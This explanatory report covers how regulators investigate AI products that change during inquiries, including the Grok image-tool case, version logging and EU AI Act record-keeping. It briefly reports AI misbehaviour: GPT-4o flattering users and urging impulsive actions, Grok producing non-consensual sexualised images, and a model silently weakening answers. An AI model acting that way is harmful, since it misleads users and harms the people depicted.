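# Enforcing rules against an AI product that changes during the investigation

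## What can change in an AI product, and what an investigator needs to establish

An AI product such as a chatbot or an image generator runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it at any time without the user installing anything. Authorities that enforce consumer, data-protection or online-safety law against such products often take months or years to reach a decision. By then the product may differ from the one that prompted the complaint, and investigators have to work out what the earlier version did from whatever evidence remains.

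Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question on 3 March and gets a full answer. On 24 March the same user types the same words and gets a refusal. The chatbot's name is the same and no notice of a change has appeared. The provider may have replaced the model, reworded its hidden instructions, tightened a filter or moved the account into a different test group. It may also have changed nothing, since a language model picks its words partly at random and can respond differently to the same question.

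Users of Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, came close to this situation. At launch, the product weakened some answers about building advanced AI systems and did not tell the user. Anthropic had disclosed this safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page document (Fortune, 2026). The company apologised and promised on 11 June that, from that week, flagged requests would go visibly to another model, Opus 4.8 (WinBuzzer, 2026). US export controls then forced Fable 5 offline. When it returned on 1 July, some routine coding and debugging requests would also go to Opus 4.8, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). A programmer who sent the same request on 10 June and 1 July may therefore have received answers from two different models under one product name.

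### The layers of the system state

The system state is everything that determines the product's behaviour at a given moment. Its layers differ in how fast a provider can change them and in what an outsider would notice when they change.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. New weights usually take weeks or months to train and test, but a provider with two sets ready can move its traffic from one to the other in about a day. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back a version of its model o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Regular users may recognise new weights by a change of tone, but they can rarely say what else is different. Sometimes the provider can't either. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that measuring and describing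 such differences was still a research problem.

An engineer can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before the user's own words, in minutes. Users do not see it unless the provider publishes it. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped most final responses at 100 words. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, found a 3% drop on one of them and removed the line on 20 April, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A system prompt can also change without the provider intending it. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, blamed an unauthorised edit at about 3:15 in the morning for an incident on 14 May 2025, and VentureBeat reported that the company began publishing Grok's prompts in response.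 Two months later a change to code elsewhere in the system brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A published prompt is therefore useful evidence, but it may not contain every instruction that was in use.

A filter checks the request or the answer separately from the model. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new filter, announced on 7 August 2026, cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Someone who asked about a lab result in July could have triggered the fallback and, with the same words a month later, received Fable 5's own answer. Whether users notice a filter depends on whether the provider shows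 them when it triggers. Anthropic also lets users turn off automatic switching to the weaker model, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation, so two people who send the same words on the same day can get different results, one an answer and the other a refusal.

Retrieval and tools determine what the model can look up and do, such as searching the web, reading a file or making an image. Providers add and remove them in ordinary software releases. Changes in how the product handles material behind the scenes are much harder to spot than a missing button. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, a bug in Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause even with access to the source code, while users could see only the symptoms. The pages that web search finds can also change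 without the provider doing anything.

Sampling settings control how the product selects each next word from the candidates the model has scored, and a related setting limits how long a reasoning model works before it answers. A provider can change either almost immediately. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time on two settings of GPT-5.2 and mistakenly shortened it on a third, "Extended". It restored Extended on 4 February and disclosed the mistake in a release note with that date. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than before, although the label hadn't changed.

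Many products contain several models and a router that sends each request to one of them, so the model can change from one message to the next. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that send high-risk requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model. Requests can also be misrouted by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine adjustment on 29 August raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same faulty server, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others had none, and their complaints contradicted each other. The label on the screen may not show which model answered. In August 2026, users in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* reported getting answers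 from a small model under the name of a larger one. The reply that closed the thread explained that account activity could limit access to certain models, but withheld the details of the checks. These are users' own reports, and they don't show how often the label was wrong.

Access rules determine who can use which functions, based on subscription, age, country or identity check. A provider can change them at once, and the people who lose a function will notice, but an investigator with another type of account may see no difference. Staged and regional rollouts make this harder because several system states are live on the same day. The selection of OpenAI models available through Amazon's cloud service varies by region, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 each reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic at first had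 difficulty distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

### Dated versions and product names

Developers who build on a model can often choose between a fixed version and a name that points to whichever version is current. Anthropic's older model IDs contain a date. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, a stored copy that does not change, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot in that series. But an ID without a date is not always an alias. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has issued undated IDs that each refer to one fixed snapshot, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*.

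OpenAI changed the snapshot behind the model name "chat-latest" four times between 28 May and 7 October 2026. It also changed what the name meant. In June the name referred to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by August it referred to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. If a test log records only "chat-latest", an investigator needs the date of the test and must know which snapshot the name pointed to that day to identify the model.

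The name "ChatGPT" is even less specific, because it covers every layer at once. According to OpenAI, when it retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. If a complainant reopens an old conversation in front of an investigator and asks another question, the answer may come from a different model from the one that gave the earlier answers.

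Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay the same, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and produce small differences in behaviour. An investigator can therefore use the ID to identify the weights, but still needs to establish whether and when the other components changed.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows how several layers of a product can change within a week. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The company began to roll out new weights on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.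 By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In six days, ChatGPT ran on the old weights, on new weights with one system prompt, on the new weights with another system prompt, and on the old weights again. During both changes of weights, two people writing at the same minute could have been using different models. The start date also needs checking, because the same OpenAI account opens by dating the update to 25 April, which is when the rollout ended.

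Little of this was public at the time. OpenAI's release note of 25 April described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The company later conceded that it had not announced the update proactively and that its notes had contained too little information. It had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI could reconstruct which version ran on which day much more easily than how often that version had given sycophantic answers.

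### Three questions that need different evidence

An investigator looking into such a week has to establish what the product did on a past date, what it does now, and whether the fix works. The investigator can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Testing today's product cannot show how it behaved in the past. Evidence of past behaviour has to come from the period in question: the provider's records, stored copies of the model and the system around it, and saved outputs. Present behaviour is the easiest to examine because anyone with an account can send requests and count the results, but the count holds only for that date, type of account and region.

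An investigator needs to establish whether a fix caused any improvement and whether it stays in place. Bad outputs may become less frequent because the fix worked, because users stopped asking, or because a filter now catches the exact wording in the complaint but misses paraphrases. To distinguish these explanations, a tester has to send the same set of requests, including reworded ones, to the product with and without the fix, then repeat the test later in case the provider has undone it. A rollback to an earlier version needs testing too. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process only after the rollback. An outsider cannot tell from the rollback alone how sycophantic the older version was.

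Liability and penalties depend mostly on what the company has already done. How long the violation lasted often matters too, as it does for fines under EU law, so the authority needs to establish when it started and when it ended. An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, concerns what will happen next, so the court wants to know about the current product and the fix.

American law draws this line sharply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can ask a federal court for an injunction against anyone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the agency argued that the same power let it recover money from wrongdoers. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Skadden's *Supreme Court Curbs FTC’s Authority To Seek Monetary Relief in Federal Court* (2021)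 quotes Justice Breyer's statement that the provision concerns relief that is "prospective, not retrospective". Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that to obtain restitution, the FTC must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings. The separation is not complete everywhere, since a fix can reduce a penalty and past violations help to persuade a court that more will follow.

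### Stages of a proceeding and standards of proof

Many regulatory cases pass through similar stages, though names and details differ between countries. The authority begins with an information request, a formal demand for documents and answers. For an AI product, the request has to specify the dates, layers of the product and groups of users it covers. Otherwise, the company can truthfully describe the system in a state the complainant never encountered.

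If the evidence suggests a breach, the authority issues a provisional finding that sets out the apparent breach and the evidence for it. The European Commission calls these preliminary findings, while Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, issues a provisional notice of contravention. The document describes the product as it was when officials collected their evidence, which may be several versions ago.

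The company then has a right of reply. It may deny that the product behaved as alleged, or say that the product no longer behaves that way. The authority has to treat these defences separately because the second does not answer the allegation about past behaviour. In the final decision, the authority finds a breach or closes the case, and it may impose a fine, order changes or accept commitments, which are binding promises from the company.

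A court may issue an order on appeal, or because the authority needs a power that only a court has. An order that names one model version can be out of date within weeks. An order that describes the forbidden behaviour lasts longer, but leaves more room to argue about whether a new version breaches it.

An authority needs more proof as a case proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the FTC needs only a "reason to believe" that a violation is under way or imminent to seek an injunction. A handful of saved outputs might be enough for that. To win an ordinary civil case, a party must show that its account is more likely than not to be true (the "balance of probabilities" in England, the "preponderance of the evidence" in the United States). EU courts reviewing the Commission's competition decisions ask whether its evidence is precise and consistent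 enough to support the finding, and don't use a formula of this kind.

Higher standards of proof apply when the consequences are more serious. American courts generally require "clear and convincing" evidence before they hold a company in civil contempt for disobeying an injunction, so a regulator may need better evidence to show that a fix has failed than it needed to obtain the order. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so uncertainty about which system state was live on the day in question may defeat a prosecution even if it would do little harm to a civil claim.

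### Why companies change a product under investigation

Companies usually have a legitimate reason to change a product during an inquiry, above all to stop harm, even though the change can destroy or obscure evidence and look like concealment. When OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, it removed the configuration an investigator would have wanted to test, but leaving it in place would have exposed hundreds of millions of people to it for longer. Other changes are routine releases that engineers planned before any complaint arrived, or repairs to unrelated faults. Some follow from government action, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did. Regulators often press for a quick correction while they are still collecting evidence of the original fault. This conflict became acute in 2026, when xAI repeatedly changed Grok's image tool while authorities were examining it.

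## Grok in 2026: an image tool changed repeatedly while authorities examined it

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk, who controls xAI and the social network X, announced that X users could use Grok to edit images on the network. Users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children, and posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. By 20 January the companies had changed the tool at least four times.

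Much of the public chronology comes from an interim judgment that the Amsterdam District Court (2026) issued on 26 March. Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online sexual abuse, had sued xAI, the American company X Corp. and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), the Irish company that runs X in Europe.

People could use Grok's image tool by mentioning the @grok account in a post on X, opening a Grok page inside X (which the companies call Grok-in-X), visiting grok.com or using a separate phone app. A button beside images on X took users to the app or website, where another button let them post the result back to X. Each route could have its own filters and access rules, so a claim that Grok refuses a request means little unless it specifies the route.

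### Four changes in January

According to the companies, xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of minors around 4 January, partly with filters that reject certain types of request. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop people using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The companies later said that xAI had strengthened its safeguards for real people again on 20 January, and that these safeguards applied worldwide to @grok, Grok-in-X and grok.com.

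The dates of 4 and 20 January come from a letter the companies' lawyers wrote in March in answer to the lawsuit. The lawyers wrote that the later safeguards had been in place "as of at least" 20 January, so they may have started earlier. The 4 January change involved filters, at least in part, and the 9 January change involved access rules. The companies did not say whether the other two changes were to the model's weights, its system prompt or a filter.

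On 14 January, X announced a block on image edits through the Grok account. Two days later, The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of real, clothed women into sexualised videos, and had posted such material on X with no sign of moderation. The videos show that the problem continued after the announcement, but they contradict the announcement only if the reporters used the Grok account to make them.

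### Who investigates, and under which rules

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January, Ofcom called X's new measures "a welcome development" and said the investigation would continue.

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires a platform to assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it, remove it quickly and keep children away from pornography. The platform must also update its risk assessment before making a significant change to the service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

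On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why its case covered X but not xAI. The Act regulates services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Someone who makes an image alone in the Grok app is not sharing it with other users. If Grok has not searched the web to make the image, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then it requires the provider to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone product. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks and asking the company for answers.

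The same picture could therefore be outside the Act when a user made it in the app and come under it once the user posted it on X. Ofcom was also investigating the company that ran the platform, while another company, xAI, trained and maintained the model and its safeguards. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence in the UK, and on 6 February creating or requesting one without consent became an offence too, so whether a user committed a crime by making an image could depend on when they made it.

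Data-protection law applies to xAI more easily, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whichever route the user takes. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection authority, opened an investigation of both X and xAI. It covers the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built in appropriate safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry that month under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). On 14 January, the day of X's announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI under state law on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Two days later he demanded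 that the company stop producing such images.

The European Commission, which had already ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, opened a new case on 26 January. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will establish whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on the network in the EU. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that the relevant rules are Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which oblige very large platforms to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services.

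In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on that. This part of the case, like Ofcom's questions about risk assessment, does not depend on recovering an old version of Grok, because an investigator can read the reports and check their dates.

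### The Amsterdam case and the test of 9 March

Jahangir reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 4 February it demanded that the companies stop Grok from undressing real people without their consent and from producing child sexual abuse material. It received no reply, and it applied to the court on 19 February and served its summons five days later.

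The companies' lawyers answered on 6 March, six days before the hearing. They wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's current image functions permitted either kind of image, and described the safeguards of 4 and 20 January. They also invited Offlimits to a meeting at their office on 9 March. Because the denial concerned the current product, Offlimits could answer it with a new test and did not have to reconstruct how Grok had worked in early January.

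At the meeting, Offlimits said that its tests still produced such images, but it gave no details. The lawyers wrote the same day to ask for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Anyone trying to reproduce a fault would need this information. The account helps to determine which access rules apply, the tool identifies the route used, and the date narrows down what state the system was in. But a company that has the prompts could also block those particular words without fixing the underlying weakness.

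Later on 9 March, after the meeting, Offlimits ran the tests it later used in court. Grok turned a photograph of a real person into a video that placed the person in a sexualised context. On 11 March Offlimits sent the companies examples of the output and told them that both free and paid accounts could produce illegal images, and that Grok checked neither consent nor age. Limiting image generation to paying users evidently had not blocked every way for free users to generate images. In court the companies said that limit applied to the @grok account.

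Accounts of these few days differ on the dates. In Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, refers to a courtroom demonstration on 9 March, but the court recorded only a meeting at the lawyers' office that day and a hearing on the 12th. The judge also dated the categorical letter inconsistently, giving 6 March in the statement of facts but later treating it as written on the day of the test. This has little effect on the reasoning, since the companies maintained their denial at the hearing.

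### Why the judge did not accept the company's own test

The judge began with the companies' statements (paragraph 4.15 of the judgment). The companies had said that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material, but also that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible, and the judge found these positions inconsistent. The judge also could not see why the January measures covered Grok-in-X and grok.com but apparently not the standalone app.

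Paragraphs 4.16 and 4.17 deal with the video. Offlimits submitted screenshots of it, and the companies did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking for consent, and accepted that this involved processing the person's data. The judge treated this as enough, for interim purposes, to establish an infringement of the person's rights under the GDPR, and found it plausible that Grok still facilitated such images.

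Offlimits had also submitted images of a fictional girl whose age it put at about 14 (paragraph 4.18). The judge could not determine her age because she does not exist, and left open whether the images were legal. But the images showed that users could still test the limits, so doubt remained about this safeguard too.

The companies said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and Grok-in-X had refused them. The judge held that this was not enough to remove the doubt (paragraph 4.19). The companies had also said they had not tested prompts mentioning the age of a minor, because that is prohibited. This was a fair reason, because a successful test of that kind produces illegal material, but it meant they were claiming certainty about something they had not tested.

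The judge gave no technical reason for discounting the refusal, but there are several possible ones. The companies ran their test after Offlimits ran its own, and the system may have changed in between. They reported a result for Grok-in-X, which is not evidence of how the app would respond. The refusal could also have been due to chance or to a new filter that caught the exact wording. Nothing in the judgment suggests that xAI added such a filter between the two tests, but the refusal alone cannot rule it out.

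The companies' defence made Offlimits' task easier, because a single output disproves a claim that such output is impossible. Had the companies claimed instead that their safeguards stopped 95% of attempts, one video would have proved very little, and the court would have needed results from many requests. The judgment contains no measured rate from either side.

According to Cyprus Mail, xAI also argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users. This defence was stronger, because people can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, and no filter will recognise every version. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. A provider can also switch off a function that it cannot filter reliably.

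Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, stresses that the companies failed to show that their measures worked. Once Offlimits gave a concrete reason to doubt the measures, the companies, which knew the system, had to dispel that doubt. A few screenshots could therefore be enough, though they might not have been if Offlimits had needed to prove how often the safeguards failed.

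### The order and its limits

The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. A second ban covers producing or distributing, in the Netherlands, material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. XIUC may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either ban. The order against X Corp., which does not serve the Netherlands, applies only while Grok breaches the undressing ban. Offlimits' lawyer Karlijn Han, quoted by Jahangir, said the companies have to stop offering the undressing function worldwide.

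Each company must confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how. A company that disobeys a ban or fails to send the confirmation owes €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million. The judge justified the penalties by noting that the companies had answered Offlimits only after the summons and had then denied everything, although the facts and their own arguments gave cause for concern. In the official Dutch text from Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), the judge adds that the companies will owe nothing if they really make such images impossible. The English translation on Offlimits' website says "as" instead of "if", which wrongly suggests that the judge believed they had already done so.

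The order describes forbidden results and names no version of the model, so it also applies to later versions of Grok. It does not require a version log, test results or access for outside testers. If the companies disputed a penalty, Offlimits would have to show that Grok had produced a forbidden image on a particular day, using much the same kind of evidence it gathered on 9 March. Dutch law also allows the court to lift or reduce a penalty when compliance proves impossible, so the companies could then raise the argument about imperfect safeguards again.

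These were summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge decides urgent matters on what appears plausible, without fully examining the evidence. The decision does not bind a court that later hears the whole case. The judge decided that there was justified doubt about the safeguards in March 2026 and that the matter could not wait. The judge did not decide how many unlawful images Grok had made in January, how far that month's changes had reduced them, or whether the companies were liable to the people in the pictures. As far as the judgment shows, neither side submitted xAI's internal records of the changes or an expert's report on the model.

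### Ofcom sets part of its case aside

Ofcom had more time and formal powers to demand information. It also used its own test accounts on X and Grok in February and March, according to the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

On 14 October Ofcom announced that it had found a gap in X's age checks. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts that had not been verified as belonging to adults could still access age-gated pornography, but only in certain circumstances. The gap was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. X changed the system immediately after Ofcom raised the problem.

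Ofcom then stopped assessing X's duties on children's risk assessment, children's safety and complaints about content harmful to children. It made no finding on any of them and may return to them if new information appears. Ofcom is still investigating X's duties on illegal content, which include preventing the spread of intimate images without consent and of child sexual abuse material. It said a narrower case would let it proceed in a "timely and efficient way".

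Ofcom has not published how long the gap existed, how many accounts could get past the check or how anyone tested the repair. The duty to protect children from pornography took effect on 25 July 2025, so X could have been in breach for days or for more than a year. When Ofcom welcomed an earlier change by X in January, it kept the whole investigation going.

### Where the proceedings stand in December 2026

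No authority that opened an investigation of Grok's undressing images in early 2026 is known to have reached a final decision by early December.

| Proceeding | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ofcom, against XIUC | Open on illegal content; no provisional notice published; Ofcom aimed to give another update before the end of the year |
| European Commission, against X | Open; no preliminary findings on Grok published |
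| ICO, against X and xAI | Opened 3 February; no decision known |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Opened in February; no decision known |
| California attorney general, against xAI | Opened 14 January; no outcome known |
| Offlimits against xAI, X Corp. and XIUC | Interim order of 26 March, enforceable immediately; no appeal reported |

Dutch law gives a party four weeks to appeal a judgment in summary proceedings, so the deadline passed in late April. No appeal has been reported, but the companies may have filed one. Ofcom accepted commitments from X on 15 May, but according to Digital Policy Alert they concerned illegal hate and terrorist content.

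Private claims may settle the liability question that the Dutch judge left open. According to Stanciuc's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (2026), British Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a High Court claim against xAI that tests whether a developer is liable for sexualised images its users generate. In the United States, three teenagers from Tennessee filed suit in March, as did the city of Baltimore, Jahangir reports. A court hearing a claim for past harm will need evidence from when the images were made.

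An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. It gives regulators a more specific rule for what Grok does from now on, but they still depend on the law in force in January for the images from that month. The Commission's case is undecided, and Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

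## The provider's own records: version logs and change documentation

In their letter to Offlimits, the companies behind Grok did not specify exactly when their latest safeguards had started. A version log, a dated record of every change to the system state, would show the minute a safeguard went live and the users it covered. Outsiders can collect a product's outputs, but only the provider can directly observe which components produced them. An investigation into the product as it was on a past date therefore usually starts with the provider's own records.

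### What a version log must contain

A good log lets an outsider identify every component that handled a given request at a given minute. It needs an entry for each change to the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, sampling settings, router or access rules. Each version needs an identifier that the provider never reuses, because a label like "the new filter" will mean something else in a month. Each entry must state when the change began and stopped reaching users, with all times in a single time zone. Since providers often release a change to some users first, the entry must also state what share of users received it, in which regions, and how the provider chose them.

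The reason for the change, the approver's name and the test results may show what the company knew when it made the change, which can matter for the penalty. They do not help to reconstruct the system state.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives a similar list in its non-binding guide to technical documentation. It recommends recording when the provider made the change, when it took effect, the version, the reason, what changed, and test results from before and after. Its example is a system that helps employers decide on promotions. An insurer and a bank want faster results, so the provider adapts the software to run calculations in parallel. The provider fills in an "update sheet" listing the new code libraries, the change to the interface and every section of the documentation it had to revise. The sheet has no field for the share of users affected. That may be enough for software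 that reaches all its customers at once, but two people using a chatbot at the same minute can encounter different system states.

Suppose a chatbot provider keeps the log below, and a user in Paris complains that at 15:20 on 3 March the chatbot told her to double her dose of blood-pressure medicine.

| Component | Live from (UTC) | Live until (UTC) | Users | Reason | Approver | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
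| Weights W7 | 2 Feb, 09:00 | 3 Mar, 17:00 | Everyone not in a trial | New release | Keane | Passed all |
| System prompt P12 | 20 Feb, 10:00 | 4 Mar, 08:30 | Everyone | Shorter answers | Osei | Passed all |
| Filter F5 | 24 Feb, 06:00 | Still live | EU and UK | Block dosage advice | Keane | Caught 96% of 1,000 test requests |
| Weights W8 | 3 Mar, 13:00 | 3 Mar, 17:00 | Half of EU accounts, listed in file R31 | Trial of faster model | Lindqvist | Medical tests not run |
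| Weights W8 | 3 Mar, 17:00 | Still live | Everyone | Full release | Lindqvist | Trial data only |

The investigator converts 15:20 in Paris to 14:20 UTC. At that time, system prompt P12 and filter F5 were live for all French users, but half of EU accounts were on weights W8 and everyone else was on W7. The investigator asks for file R31 and finds the complainant's account in it, so the complainant's answer came from W8, used with P12 and F5. The log also shows that the provider started the trial without running its medical tests, and that the filter had missed 4% of test requests. After checking the log entries for tools, settings and access rules, which the table leaves out, the investigator can ask for stored copies of the exact components behind the answer.

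Now suppose the provider did not log the trial because it regarded it as an experiment. The log would show W7 answering every user until 17:00. The investigator would test W7, find that it never gives such advice, and perhaps conclude that the user had misremembered the advice or doctored her screenshot. If other complaints led the investigator to W8, he or she would still use the log to date the fault, and the date would be four hours too late.

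Even with a complete version log, an investigator may not be able to tell which model gave a particular answer. If the provider had assigned individual requests to W8 at random, instead of whole accounts, either model could have given the answer at 14:20. The investigator could identify the model only if the provider had stored a version label with each answer in its output log.

### Making the log hard to rewrite

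A company under investigation may be tempted to alter its log, and hashes make this easier to detect. A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line prompt or the weights of a large model. If someone alters a single comma, the hash changes completely, and nobody is publicly known to have produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the log contains the hash of W8, an investigator can check years later that the model the company hands over is the one it logged. The hash doesn't help if the company has deleted the model, because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash.

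Hashes can also link the entries to each other. In a hash chain, the company calculates the hash of each entry from the text of that entry together with the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, e₄ the fourth entry and h₃ the hash of the third, then:

h₄ = H(e₄, h₃)  
h₅ = H(e₅, h₄)

If in June someone changes "Medical tests not run" in the fourth entry to "Passed all", h₄ changes, and so does every later hash.

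The company could hide the edit by recalculating the chain from the fourth entry onwards, which takes seconds. To rule this out, it has to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone it does not control, such as a regulator, a notary or a time-stamping service. Since h₅ depends on all the earlier entries, depositing its 64 characters is enough to expose any later change to the log up to that point. From 1995 the American company Surety printed such a hash every week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*, where nobody could alter it afterwards. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification, courts presume that a "qualified" electronic time stamp shows the right time and that the data have not changed since. Only an officially supervised provider can issue one.

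A company that deposits a hash once a month can rewrite up to a month of entries without detection. A month can include several changes to the product. ChatGPT, for example, went through four system states in six days in April 2025.

Digital signatures show who approved an entry. The approver signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that exact text. An employee without the private key cannot forge an approval. But a company that controls all the keys can sign a new version of the entire log, so the outside deposit is still necessary.

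A chain that matches the deposited hash proves that nobody has altered the entries since the deposit, but the entries may have been false or incomplete when the provider wrote them. If the provider never logged the trial of W8, the chain will still match the hash. If an engineer gave "shorter answers" as the reason for a change made in response to a complaint, the chain will preserve the false reason.

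Providers can make omissions less likely by having their release software write the log and block any change that lacks an entry. A regulator could also require an entry every day, even when nothing has changed, so that a company would have to make a false statement to hide a trial.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets detailed record-keeping duties, but most apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Ordinary chatbots and image generators usually fall outside that class.

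Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, or to monitoring the system after its release. In the European Commission's published text, the article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, any input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but they need not include a version number. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems.

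Under Article 19, providers must keep these logs for at least six months if they control them, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the system, as AESIA's guide to records explains (AESIA, 2025). Investigations can last longer than six months. Ofcom's case on Grok was still running in December, but a provider that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted those from January by the end of July. AESIA's guide also lists integrity and authenticity among the principles of good record-keeping, but the Act does not prescribe a method for achieving them, such as hash chains.

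Providers must keep technical documentation longer than logs. Article 18 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 18*) requires them to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. They must also keep records of any changes approved by notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include the current version and its relation to earlier ones, any changes the provider planned in advance, and test reports with dates and signatures. Point 6 adds an account of the "relevant changes" the provider makes over the system's lifetime. The annex does not define "relevant", and does not mention the hour of a change or the share of users who received it. A provider could arguably comply and still be unable to say which filter was live at, for example, 14:20 on 3 March.

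A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43, to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. To decide whether a change qualifies, an authority has to compare it with the original plan, so it needs the old documentation as well as the record of the change. A provider that makes many small changes may argue that none was substantial by itself.

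Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI specifies its contents, including the model's architecture, release date and training process. The documentation covers the model but little of the product around it. It is also of limited use for establishing what the model was like on a past date if the company overwrites earlier versions. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models promise to keep those versions for ten years after the model's release.

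The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were late. The dates now are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
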